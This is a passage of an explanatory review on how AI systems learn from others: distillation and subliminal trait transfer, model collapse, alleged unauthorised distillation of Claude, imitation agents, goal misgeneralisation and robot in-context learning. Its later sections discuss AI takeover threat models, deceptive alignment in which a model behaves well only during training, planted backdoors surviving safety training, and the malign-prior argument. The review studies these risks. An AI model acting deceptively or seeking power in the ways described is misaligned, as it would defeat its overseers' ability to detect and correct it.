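$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise and β sets its scale. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair then takes more computation. At the method's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60–80% as much computation. The models were small, and the result also depends on the teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that a teacher damaged by overly aggressive unlearning produced a student that had lost general knowledge and still hadn't properly forgotten what it was meant to.

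### Losing rare cases over generations

When each student goes on to teach the next, errors can build up even if the first teacher has no bad traits. Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse*. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), they trained each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

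Sampling explains the first stage. Suppose one in a thousand of a teacher's answers deals with an unusual case, and the student trains on 1,000 answers. The chance that none of them covers the case is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If none does, a student that reproduces the frequencies in its data will never mention the case, and neither will its own students. If every generation trains only on 1,000 answers from the previous one, there is about an 84% chance that the case has disappeared by the tenth generation.

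Keeping the original human data prevents much of this, because the unusual case stays in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first generation. In their experiments, language and image models also deteriorated less when new data were added to the old than when they replaced them.

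Developers may train on model outputs without meaning to. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text intentionally.

### Copying without consent

Most leading AI companies forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training competing models on outputs from its model Claude, allegedly using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, involving over 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

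Earlier in February, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. DeepSeek had not publicly responded when Liu (2026) reported on the dispute later that month in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In the same newspaper, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Critics also point out that the US companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

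The House committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic argues that the alleged copying strengthens the case for these restrictions, because copying on that scale also requires advanced chips.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused companies gained, because a thousand good solutions can improve a model more than a million casual conversations. Anthropic also warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experiments on refusals support the weaker claim that distillation often erodes safeguards, sometimes badly. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only a little, and a developer who wants safeguards can train them in again.

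### What to check

Inspection should start with the teacher model, because the text it produces may look clean even when the model behaves badly. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. A team using someone else's model should also ask what it was trained on.

Hidden traits are more likely to pass from teacher to student if the two share a base model. Using different bases lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between bases. Any student can also copy a bias that is visible in the text. Other teams could borrow a control from Dubiński and colleagues, who had the unaltered base model answer the same prompts and trained a second student on its answers, so that any difference between the two students came from the teacher.

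That control only helps if the testers know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an unknown trait. The researchers have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, train a separate student on each, and record how each student's weights changed. A hidden trait should appear in every student to about the same degree, while skills vary from task to task, so the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across students. A skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. Exaggerating the highest-scoring direction makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. So far the researchers have tested this only on animal preferences. The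 method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it is a trait.

The team should keep the original human data in the training mix, record its share of the total, and test rare cases separately, because an average score can hide a drop in performance on them.

The student needs the same refusal tests before and after distillation, in the chat format that users will have. The system prompt also affects the results. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf 50% of the time under the training system prompt, but only 13% without it. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked, then put the teacher's animal into their stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related preference instead of the teacher's own,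 so a test for emerald alone could miss a student that now has a preference for another shade of green.

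## Training agents to learn by watching others

Most of the methods described so far copy by changing the learner's weights, so teaching a robot something new means collecting demonstrations and training it again. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) set out to train an agent that can copy whoever is present, on a task it has never seen, without further changes to its weights. The agent remembers what it sees until the end of the *episode*, one continuous run of the task. The researchers use *cultural transmission* to mean that the agent does better after watching an expert and keeps the improvement after the expert leaves.

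One practical argument for training agents to learn by watching others is that human data is expensive to collect, and tasks on building sites and in homes vary too much for a fixed set of recordings to cover. Another is privacy. A household robot that needs retraining may have to send recordings of someone's kitchen to a central server, whereas a robot that learns on the spot can keep them in its own memory. A person would still have to show it what to do, but only once or twice.

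### A game with a hidden order

The agent moves around a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns points by visiting the spheres in a particular repeating order, which the program picks at random for each episode and doesn't reveal. The first sphere always earns a point. After that, a correct sphere earns one point and a wrong one costs a point. The same order run backwards also counts as correct, so with n spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is

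$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

With five spheres there are 24 possible orders, two of them correct, and the chance is 1 in 12.

The agent can avoid guessing by watching a scripted bot, which reads the correct order from the program. The agent sees the bot move through a simulated laser scanner, but can't read its actions, so it has to work out which of its own movements would take it to the same places. It gets no reward for copying, but learns to follow by reinforcement learning because the bot's route is the easiest way to find out the hidden order. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes a short proof that the order has to be hidden for this to work, at least in simple worlds. If the agent could already see everything that determines its reward, it would learn nothing new from watching the bot.

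### Five ingredients

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested each part of their training method by removing it:

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information from one moment to the next | The agent scored nothing |
| An expert | Shows a correct order | The agent avoided the spheres and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout | Makes the bot vanish and reappear at random | The agent could follow but not remember |
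| Attention loss | Trains the agent to predict where the bot is | The agent ignored the bot and scored nothing |
| Gradually harder worlds | Adds difficulty as the agent improves | Scores in complex worlds were much lower |

Without an expert, the agent learned that it usually lost points by touching spheres, so it stopped touching them. Adding an expert bot didn't help by itself, because an agent trained without the attention loss ignored it. This loss requires the bot's exact position, but only during training.

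Dropout, in which the guide bot may disappear at any moment, makes it useful for the agent to remember the route, because an agent that always has a guide doesn't need to remember anything.

The last ingredient, automatic domain randomisation, widens the range of worlds when the agent is learning well from the bot and narrows it when the agent struggles. The worlds have to vary because an agent that always trained in the same one could memorise a route and never look at the bot. Agents that trained on the hardest worlds from the start did worse, and so did agents that trained on a random mixture of easy and hard ones.

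The training used no human data but a lot of computing. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* describes 192 copies of the simulation running at once, and the agent trained for about 100 hours before it was following well enough for the worlds to start getting harder.

### Measuring cultural transmission

To measure how much an agent gains from an expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores in three conditions:

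$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}}{2} - A_{\text{solo}}\right)$$

E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway through, and A_solo is its score when it is alone throughout.

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores nothing on its own. A pure follower scores 20 with the expert there throughout and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, so

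$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{1}{20}\left(\frac{20 + 10}{2} - 0\right) = 0.75.$$

An agent that remembers the route scores 20 in both cases, which gives a CT of 1. An agent that behaves the same with or without an expert has a CT of 0.

The measure rose and fell during training. In a simple version of the game, with four spheres on an empty field, the agent went through four phases:

1. It learned to move around and scored very little.
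2. It learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the order after the bot had left, and CT approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself, and CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising.

By the fourth phase, the agent was trying different orders, using its rewards to work out the correct one, and then following it more efficiently than the bot. The bot always went through the middle of each sphere, although touching the edge was enough. A low CT can therefore mean either that an agent can't learn from others or that it no longer needs to, and only the score can distinguish the two cases.

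Agents that trained without a bot never learned to experiment like this. Following the bot seems to have given the agent a competent start that it could improve on by trial and error, much as 25 demonstrations did for the simulated hand that learned to hammer.

### Whether the agent really copies

A higher score when the bot is present doesn't prove that the agent is copying, because the bot might only prompt it to do something it already knew how to do. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from animal research, in which some animals watch one solution to a problem and the rest watch another that works equally well. The sphere game has two such solutions, the correct order and its reverse. Over 1,000 trials, every complete correct circuit the agent made went in the direction the bot had shown.

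They then tested how long the agent remembered. The expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout stopped scoring almost as soon as the expert left.

The agent also remembered what a human had shown it. A member of the research team who knew the correct order played each task alone, and the program replayed the recording as if that person were in the world. The recorded player took a few seconds to start and never ran quite the same path twice, so copying a human was at least somewhat different from copying the bot. These tests used four spheres, and according to the supplement, the best agents had never trained with four.

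### Following a bad guide

When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it despite losing points. The agent kept to the same wrong route after the bot left.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined this failure by pairing the agent with three kinds of partner: an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing 100 times in worlds with five spheres. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than if it had moved at random. Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows an anti-expert to ten spheres gains one point for the first and loses nine for the rest, ending on −8, while an agent that stands still ends on 0. The agent received its recent rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong.

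The CT formula wouldn't reveal this failure, because it measures how faithfully an agent copies, whether or not copying helps. If the anti-expert scores −8, the agent scores −8 both with it and after it has left, and the agent would score 0 alone, then CT is a perfect 1.

Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the system keeps the skills for the intended task but competently uses them to pursue a different goal that happened to fit its training. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. With the anti-expert, the agent still got past every obstacle but went to the wrong spheres. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, its skills failed, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent.

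The reward always favoured the correct order, so this failure differs from goal misspecification, where the training objective is itself wrong (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the difference). But every bot in training knew the correct order, so following the bot and visiting the spheres in the rewarded order led to the same behaviour, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. The driver who learned to keep braking because the brake was already on had the same problem.

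The same fault appears in CoinRun, a simpler game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents trained on such levels ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere in the middle. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their scores, so they had not learned to look for it. Agents trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth did learn to go to it wherever it was.

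That fix worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues stress how hard it is to anticipate every feature that might matter. They designed many of their examples to produce the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. The agent that followed anti-experts is stronger evidence, because its developers built it for another purpose.

### Experts who are sometimes wrong

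As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of experts, including unreliable ones and ones with different goals. The agent should then learn when to copy, whom to copy and when to find things out for itself.

The closest test so far comes from *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In one of its tasks, agents had four attempts to work out a hidden sequence of digits. They gained a point for each correct digit and lost one for an error, which also ended the attempt. During training, a program that was given the sequence answered alongside them. The researchers corrupted some of its information so that it made mistakes, and they hid the program more often with each attempt until the agents were alone in the last one.

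Agents did best if they had trained with a moderately unreliable program. They relied too much on a program that was too accurate, and so learned less about working things out for themselves, but they never learned to watch one that was too random. In behavioural cloning, by contrast, better demonstrations usually produce better learners. In a harder task, where agents had to find and follow another agent, the best program to train with was more accurate but still imperfect.

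Cook and colleagues then removed the program and let each generation of agents watch the best of the one before. Later generations beat both the unreliable program and agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. By contrast, errors tend to build up when language models train on each other's text for generations. One likely reason is that Cook's agents also got rewards, which distinguished improvements from mistakes.

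None of this shows that an agent would stop following a guide that is always wrong (an anti-expert). A guide that makes occasional mistakes is still worth following on average, but the agent would have to learn from its own losses that an anti-expert is not. Nobody seems to have trained the sphere agent with a mixture of experts and anti-experts and then repeated the test by Shah and colleagues.

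Research in this area has also made it fairly easy for agents to choose whom to copy. In the digit task, agents saw their predecessors listed in order of performance. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the two-dimensional game that the sphere game grew out of, assumed that learners could see how well each expert was doing, and left the case of experts with different goals to later work. People in a kitchen have no visible scores, and even a skilled person may be the wrong one to copy. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) points out that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another.

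An agent can do worse by relying too much on a guide, even a good one. In simulations in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), one type of learner did worse after watching an expert than the same type did alone. It had apparently learned too little about anything off the expert's path, which is also a problem with behavioural cloning.

### Outside the sphere game

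Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, because they tested recordings of only one person and a navigation game gives people few different ways to behave. They also can't tell whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. Moving the spheres as the expert leaves would show which, but they didn't try it.

The method also assumes that a first reward is easy to find, the task needs no fine motor control, episodes are short, and no mistake is permanent. Putting a cup on a shelf violates at least two of these assumptions.

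Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried something harder, a game like Minecraft in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. There are 22 achievements to reach. They adapted the CT formula to compare agents that had trained with an expert in view and agents that had trained without one:

| Training condition | Average achievements |
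|---|---|
| Expert never visible | 15.44 |
| Expert visible throughout | 14.44 |
| Expert visible for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |
| The expert itself | 15.84 |

These figures give a CT of −0.056, and adding an attention loss raised it to −0.010. Both are indistinguishable from zero, and Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't help agents learn from others in this game.

The experiment could hardly have detected learning from the expert, though, because the expert was only 0.4 achievements better than agents that had never seen it. Even an agent that learned everything the expert knew would have had a CT of 0.4 ÷ 15.84, or about 0.025, well within the margin of error of 0.08. A fair test needs an expert that can do something the learner can't.

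The agents did benefit from each other in another way, by using each other's crafting tables. In over 90% of the cases where an agent used a table, another agent had built it, compared with about 75% if the four agents had picked tables at random.

### What a robot can pick up from one demonstration

Robotics researchers now pursue the same aim under the name *in-context learning*. The robot receives a demonstration as input alongside the camera picture, and its weights stay fixed, so the demonstration serves as an instruction rather than as training data. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends, as a first check, changing only the demonstration and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. This check resembles the two-solution test.

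Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, studied when a robot can learn from a demonstration. In their main test, a simulated robot had to reproduce a new drawing after one human demonstration, with the board turned to a new angle. Its errors were 80.7% lower than those of a robot given only a picture of the finished drawing. In tests on a physical arm, errors were 47.9% lower. Unlike the picture, the demonstration shows the order and direction of every stroke. The drawings got worse when the researchers left the actions out of the demonstration or kept fewer than one camera frame per second.

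The number of different tasks mattered most in training, more than the number of demonstrations of each. The simulated robot trained on 2,000 drawings, with five demonstrations of each. A robot trained on only a few tasks can manage without relying much on the demonstration, just as an agent in an unchanging world can ignore the bot.

A laundry experiment showed what happens with too little variety. The robot had trained on only three ways of folding a shirt, and the researchers compared showing it the required fold with telling it:

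| Required fold | Successes after a demonstration | Successes after a spoken or written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Right sleeve | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Bottom up | 15 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In 12 of the 16 failures after a demonstration, the robot did all or part of a different fold, sometimes competently. This looks a lot like goal misgeneralisation, because the robot had the skill but applied it to the wrong task.

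A robot can observe a demonstration closely and still mistake its goal. *ICLR* (2026) points out that the same actions can be consistent with several goals. Someone who moves a cup from the sink to a tray may be setting the tray or clearing the sink, and one demonstration doesn't show which. Ordinary demonstrations also don't record how hard the person pressed. To address this, *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) adds a record of the contact forces.

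GEN-1.5, a robot model released in August 2026, has shown the widest range of skills so far. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, it averaged a 59% success rate across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration can come from a person with handheld grippers, from the robot itself or from a simulator. In some cases the robot can copy a person who does the task by hand in front of its cameras, which is the closest any of these robots comes to the agent in the sphere game. After one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and worked out the movements in between.

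A little training still helps a great deal. Five minutes of demonstrations (about 50) and ten small weight updates raised the average to 83%. Generalist AI also says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle. The tasks are all short, partly because the demonstration and the robot's recent observations have to share 30 seconds of memory.

Generalist AI never trained GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from single demonstrations, and doesn't know exactly why it can. The company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that is right, one demonstration is enough because the model has already learned from a great many others. GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months on recordings of physical work, some of them made in people's homes. DeepMind's agent needed no human data before it first encountered a human, but it could only run between spheres.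 GEN-1.5 can open a jar, but collecting the recordings for its earlier training raises the cost and privacy problems that DeepMind's team hoped to avoid.

### Examples in a language model's prompt

Language models learned from examples in their prompts before robots did. According to Generalist AI, GPT-3 averaged about 45% accuracy across a wide set of language tasks with one example in its prompt, and up to about 65% with around a hundred.

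*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that these models mainly learn the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and learn much less about exactly how each question relates to its answer.

Models that learn from examples can also pick up a habit nobody intended. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer works out a sum. Each sum contained two letters whose values were unknown, and the computer asked the user for them before answering. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a sum had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was. The prompt said that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values, but in every example the computer had asked a question first. Gopher learned to do the same, a habit similar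 to the sphere agent's following.

Examples are less useful so far when a language model has to control a robot. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a 2026 result in which showing the model one demonstration brought no overall gain when it chose the robot's actions directly. One difficulty is that such an agent makes tens or hundreds of decisions in an episode, and a demonstration shown only at the start may be of little use by the fiftieth. The paper therefore treats choosing which part to show, and when, as a separate problem. In *SAIL* (2026), a model that handles both images and text instead writes out the arm's whole path in advance, using a few successful examples, and then revises it based on the results of earlier attempts.

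## Judging whether an imitator of humans is safe

Some researchers worry about a far worse failure than those described so far, in which an advanced AI system takes power from people and humanity dies out. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system trained only to imitate humans is very unlikely to do this. Both also worked on the learner described earlier that asks its demonstrator for help when its models disagree. Critics question whether training would produce a faithful imitator, and whether a faithful one would be very useful.

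### From human behaviour to a safe machine

The argument has five steps:

1. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, leaving everyone else defenceless.
3. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
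5. So an advanced imitator probably wouldn't do it.

Cohen and Hutter claim only that an accurate imitator of humans would be unlikely to end humanity. It might still lie, steal or start wars, because people do.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with reinforcement learning. A trial-and-error agent may understand what people want, but training selects its actions for reward, and an agent that plans far ahead may get more reward by taking control. Training an imitator instead pushes it to behave like a person, and human behavior is fairly safe. They therefore want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without burdening imitators in the same way.

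Most of the technical objections concern step 1, which is about machine learning, while steps 2 and 3 are about people. Ordinary testing can't settle whether step 1 holds, because a takeover would be one rare act among a vast number of normal ones. If testers check a million of an imitator's actions and find nothing catastrophic, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that takes a billion actions a day would commit 3,000 catastrophic ones. Testing also covers only the situations that the testers thought of. Both sides therefore argue mainly about what kind of network tends to result from training.

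### What people do with power

Grilo (2024) posted an early version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter objected to step 2. The commenter pointed out that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Some, the commenter argued, would surely choose to rule over everyone else.

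Grilo replied that most people stop taking big risks for more wealth once they are comfortable, and that they usually gain power slowly. A good imitator would share both habits. The commenter agreed about the risks but thought many people would take ten trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they could. The commenter would be surprised if the share were below 10%.

Neither of them seriously disputed step 3. Nearly everyone has family and friends they want to keep alive, and a ruler with no subjects has nobody to admire them. So the objection leaves the case against extinction mostly intact, but it shows that the argument offers little against tyranny. The commenter also thought imitators were probably safe, but because they wouldn't be very powerful, a reason that no longer holds if they become powerful.

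An imitator could also face conditions that no person has. Cohen had already discussed this online, after asking whether people could avoid dangerous AI by building only systems that imitate humans. In his proposal, groups of people would live in houses with a computer and respond to whatever appeared on its screen. A system would learn to respond as they did, and engineers would run many fast copies of it, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

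Commenters asked what those copies would think they were. The copies might remember childhoods that never happened, or work out that they and the colleagues they managed were imitations. None of this would be in the training data, and a real person might panic or go mad in the same position. Some copies might develop ambitions to remake the world according to their own ideals.

Cohen's answer was to train on well-adjusted people and then ask what those people would do in such a situation. He doubted that everyone would end up dead, however strange things became for them. He also thought moderate errors in copying human values were tolerable, because complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error. The operators could keep the copies in line with rewards and punishments, which take almost no resources to give to a simulation. Another participant was less comfortable with this,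 because that much power over the copies might corrupt the operators.

Researchers could give people and their imitators the same simulated jobs, with steadily growing authority, and see whether the imitators begin to behave differently from the people. This would test step 1 and, to some extent, steps 2 and 3, although no simulation can give anyone real control over humanity.

### A planner without human limits

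In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to step 1. He expects a flexible network trained on human decisions to learn roughly the process that produced them, and that process includes planning. But the network won't learn the process exactly, so imitation "might produce an AI which implements an unaligned planning process". In his example, a person plans only a certain distance ahead, but the network learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal.

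The limits could disappear because training tends to favour simple explanations. "Do whatever best achieves X" is a shorter rule than "achieve X the way a person would", which also has to describe the person's laziness, habits and scruples.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out the shorter rule. Suppose a learner weighs explanations as the ideal statistical reasoner would, and describing a ruthless planner takes 1,000 bits less than describing a human-like one. The learner then starts out favoring the ruthless planner by a factor of 2^1000. Suppose also that whenever a person settles for a good-enough result, the ruthless planner gave that action half the probability that the human-like one did. Each such action halves the advantage. After 1,000 of them the two models are equally likely, and after 1,100 the human-like model leads by a factor of 2^100. Large training sets contain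 far more than 1,100 examples of people settling for good-enough results.

A learner might also treat people as perfect optimisers only in the few situations where they acted that way. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely, because explaining the whole dataset would then take two accounts of human behaviour when one would do. They add that nobody has ever tried to take over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would take over the world to finish it.

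When Cohen made an earlier version of this argument, Krueger called it very good but wasn't sure how decisive it was. A neural network doesn't keep a list of explanations and weigh them all. Krueger imagines it learning in sudden insights, first that people plan and only later that they plan with limits and shortcuts. In between, the network could be dangerous because it would plan without those limits. Another participant worried that further training might never add the limits. If an early version of the agent had slightly wrong values, training could improve its predictions by making it better at working out what a human would do, without correcting its values.

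Researchers could look for Krueger's dangerous period by saving copies of a network throughout training and testing each one for planning and for human limits. If the limits reliably appear later than planning, the simplest precaution is never to let a partly trained copy act in the world. The other worry is harder to test, because an agent that merely works out what a human would do can give the same answers as one with human values.

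Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, made the related point in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but say that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a manager's next email, a system may have to work out how the manager would get some computers built. The system then outputs a prediction of the email, and nothing leads it to use the plan for anything else.

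They also discuss a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an AI system comes to believe it is a character in a tale of AI takeover and plays the part. They reply that a human author can describe a takeover in outline but can't write a plan that would work, so a faithful imitation of the author can't either. Unlike the main argument, which depends on human motives, this reply depends on humans being unable to plan a takeover, so it would fail if the imitator became much more capable than the people it copied.

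### Good behaviour only during training

Treacherous models, which copy a person faithfully until betrayal works to their advantage, are an example of what Hubinger and colleagues called *deceptive alignment* in 2019. In their account, the network contains an optimiser, a part that searches for the outputs that best serve its own goal. The optimiser behaves well during training because it has learned that training changes networks that perform badly.

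A network with such a hidden agent would still predict what a person would do and could fit the data as well as a faithful imitator, so low prediction error is no evidence for step 1.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, and that it claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. Hubinger says the reasoning applies to any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter give two arguments in response to the version about imitation.

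Their first argument is that training does not select for the beliefs the hidden agent would need. According to the 2019 paper, the agent "must have an objective that extends across parameter updates", so it must care about something that happens after the present answer. But training selects only for accurate predictions, and to make those, the agent need not represent anything beyond the computation that produces one answer and then ends. During training, it never observes its outputs changing anything outside that computation. Believing that it runs on a computer on Earth and that people will later use it would make the agent more complicated without improving any prediction.

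This argument is less convincing for language models, whose training text describes how companies train and release language models. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator must know a great deal about the world, but they distinguish this knowledge from treating its own outputs as actions that affect the world. It isn't clear that this distinction still holds once developers tell a model what it is and connect it to real tools.

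The second argument is that the agent couldn't protect itself from training. Its only useful work during training would be to approve the human-like answer every time, which doesn't require intelligence. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and musicians. If engineers stop training it on music, it gradually loses that ability as the same parameters adapt to pictures. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because some network designs use the same parameters for many purposes.

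Researchers can test the claim that training wears away unused behaviour by planting a hidden behaviour and seeing whether it fades. In experiments published in 2024, Hubinger and others trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The behaviour often survived later safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. This is evidence against relying on training to remove unused behaviour. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiments don't show that training on human data would produce a deceptive agent.

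### Explanations that contain manipulators

Deceptive alignment results from imperfect training, but in 2016 Paul Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor might be unsafe. Such a predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced its data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. This weighting is called the *universal prior* or *Solomonoff prior*, and Christiano expected predictions based on it to be "really weird".

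A very short program can simulate a whole universe. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument, "a lot of the programs will contain agents with preferences", and these agents will try to influence the predictions. They might guess that someone was using such a predictor to make important decisions. They could then make their program output exactly the data the predictor had seen, so that the predictor came to rely on it, and insert a false prediction at a crucial moment. For an imitator, the false prediction would be an action that no human would take, such as helping to build an AI that serves the agents.

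Cohen and Hutter accept that this is a coherent explanation of the data but think it is too complicated to get much weight. The manipulators would have to choose our world from all the worlds worth manipulating. A program that picked a world directly from the same collection, without manipulators, would make the same predictions and be shorter. If leaving out the manipulators saves 20 bits, the program with them gets about a millionth as much weight as the one without. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who finds the manipulators plausible should also suspect that their own experiences are a broadcast by hidden beings.

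Christiano thought the manipulators' weight might be greater than one in a million or one in a billion, which he considered enormous in this setting. An ordinary explanation has to specify one camera or keyboard in a huge universe, which takes many bits. He thought manipulators who look for important decisions are more likely to find the right location than a random guess is. Cohen and Hutter answer that the manipulators have to specify the same location, so they save no bits.

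Cohen had also objected that beings inside a program can't see the program's output and so can't control it. Christiano replied that a very old civilisation could try a great many output channels with little effort. Most attempts would fail, but very few of the possible output rules would happen to record a particular camera either.

Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, moved some way towards it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't account for the fact that anyone who makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, so it treats data from the inside of a star as a serious alternative to data from a robot's camera. Manipulators who care only about decision-makers can rule out the star, which gives their explanation some advantage. But Wyeth notes that their universe would have to be simple, produce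 intelligent life fairly early, and have the computing power for a great many simulations, and that its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

Since nobody can run an ideal predictor, no experiment can settle the disagreement directly. Formal proofs about which explanation is shorter would help. It also matters how closely real networks resemble an ideal predictor, since simulating a universe takes far more computation than a network uses to produce an answer. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly right for the systems people will build.

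### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Even if imitation is safe, people may build something more dangerous first because it is easier. In the discussion of Cohen's proposal, one participant argued that accurately imitating a human is a much narrower goal than being a capable agent. An agent whose goal is to win needs only the facts about people that help it win. An imitator also has to reproduce their mistakes, moods and memories, because nobody knows which details can safely be left out. As evidence, the participant noted that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did.

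Cohen replied that a system can't take over the world without a very good model of how people think strategically, so it would face much the same difficulty. Game-playing agents also have an unusual advantage, because they can use themselves as a model of their opponents.

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave another reason to expect imitators to be limited. People keep learning for years and sometimes have ideas nobody has had before. He argues that a system trained to imitate them can copy what they know at a given moment but not how they learn.

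Byrnes's main example is a *deep Q network*, a type of reinforcement learner that DeepMind used in 2013 to play Atari games. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is trained on the moves of a deep Q network as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to expert play. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the sequence of moves. If the deep Q network kept learning, it might discover strategies it hadn't used in those million steps, but Byrnes says the transformer won't.

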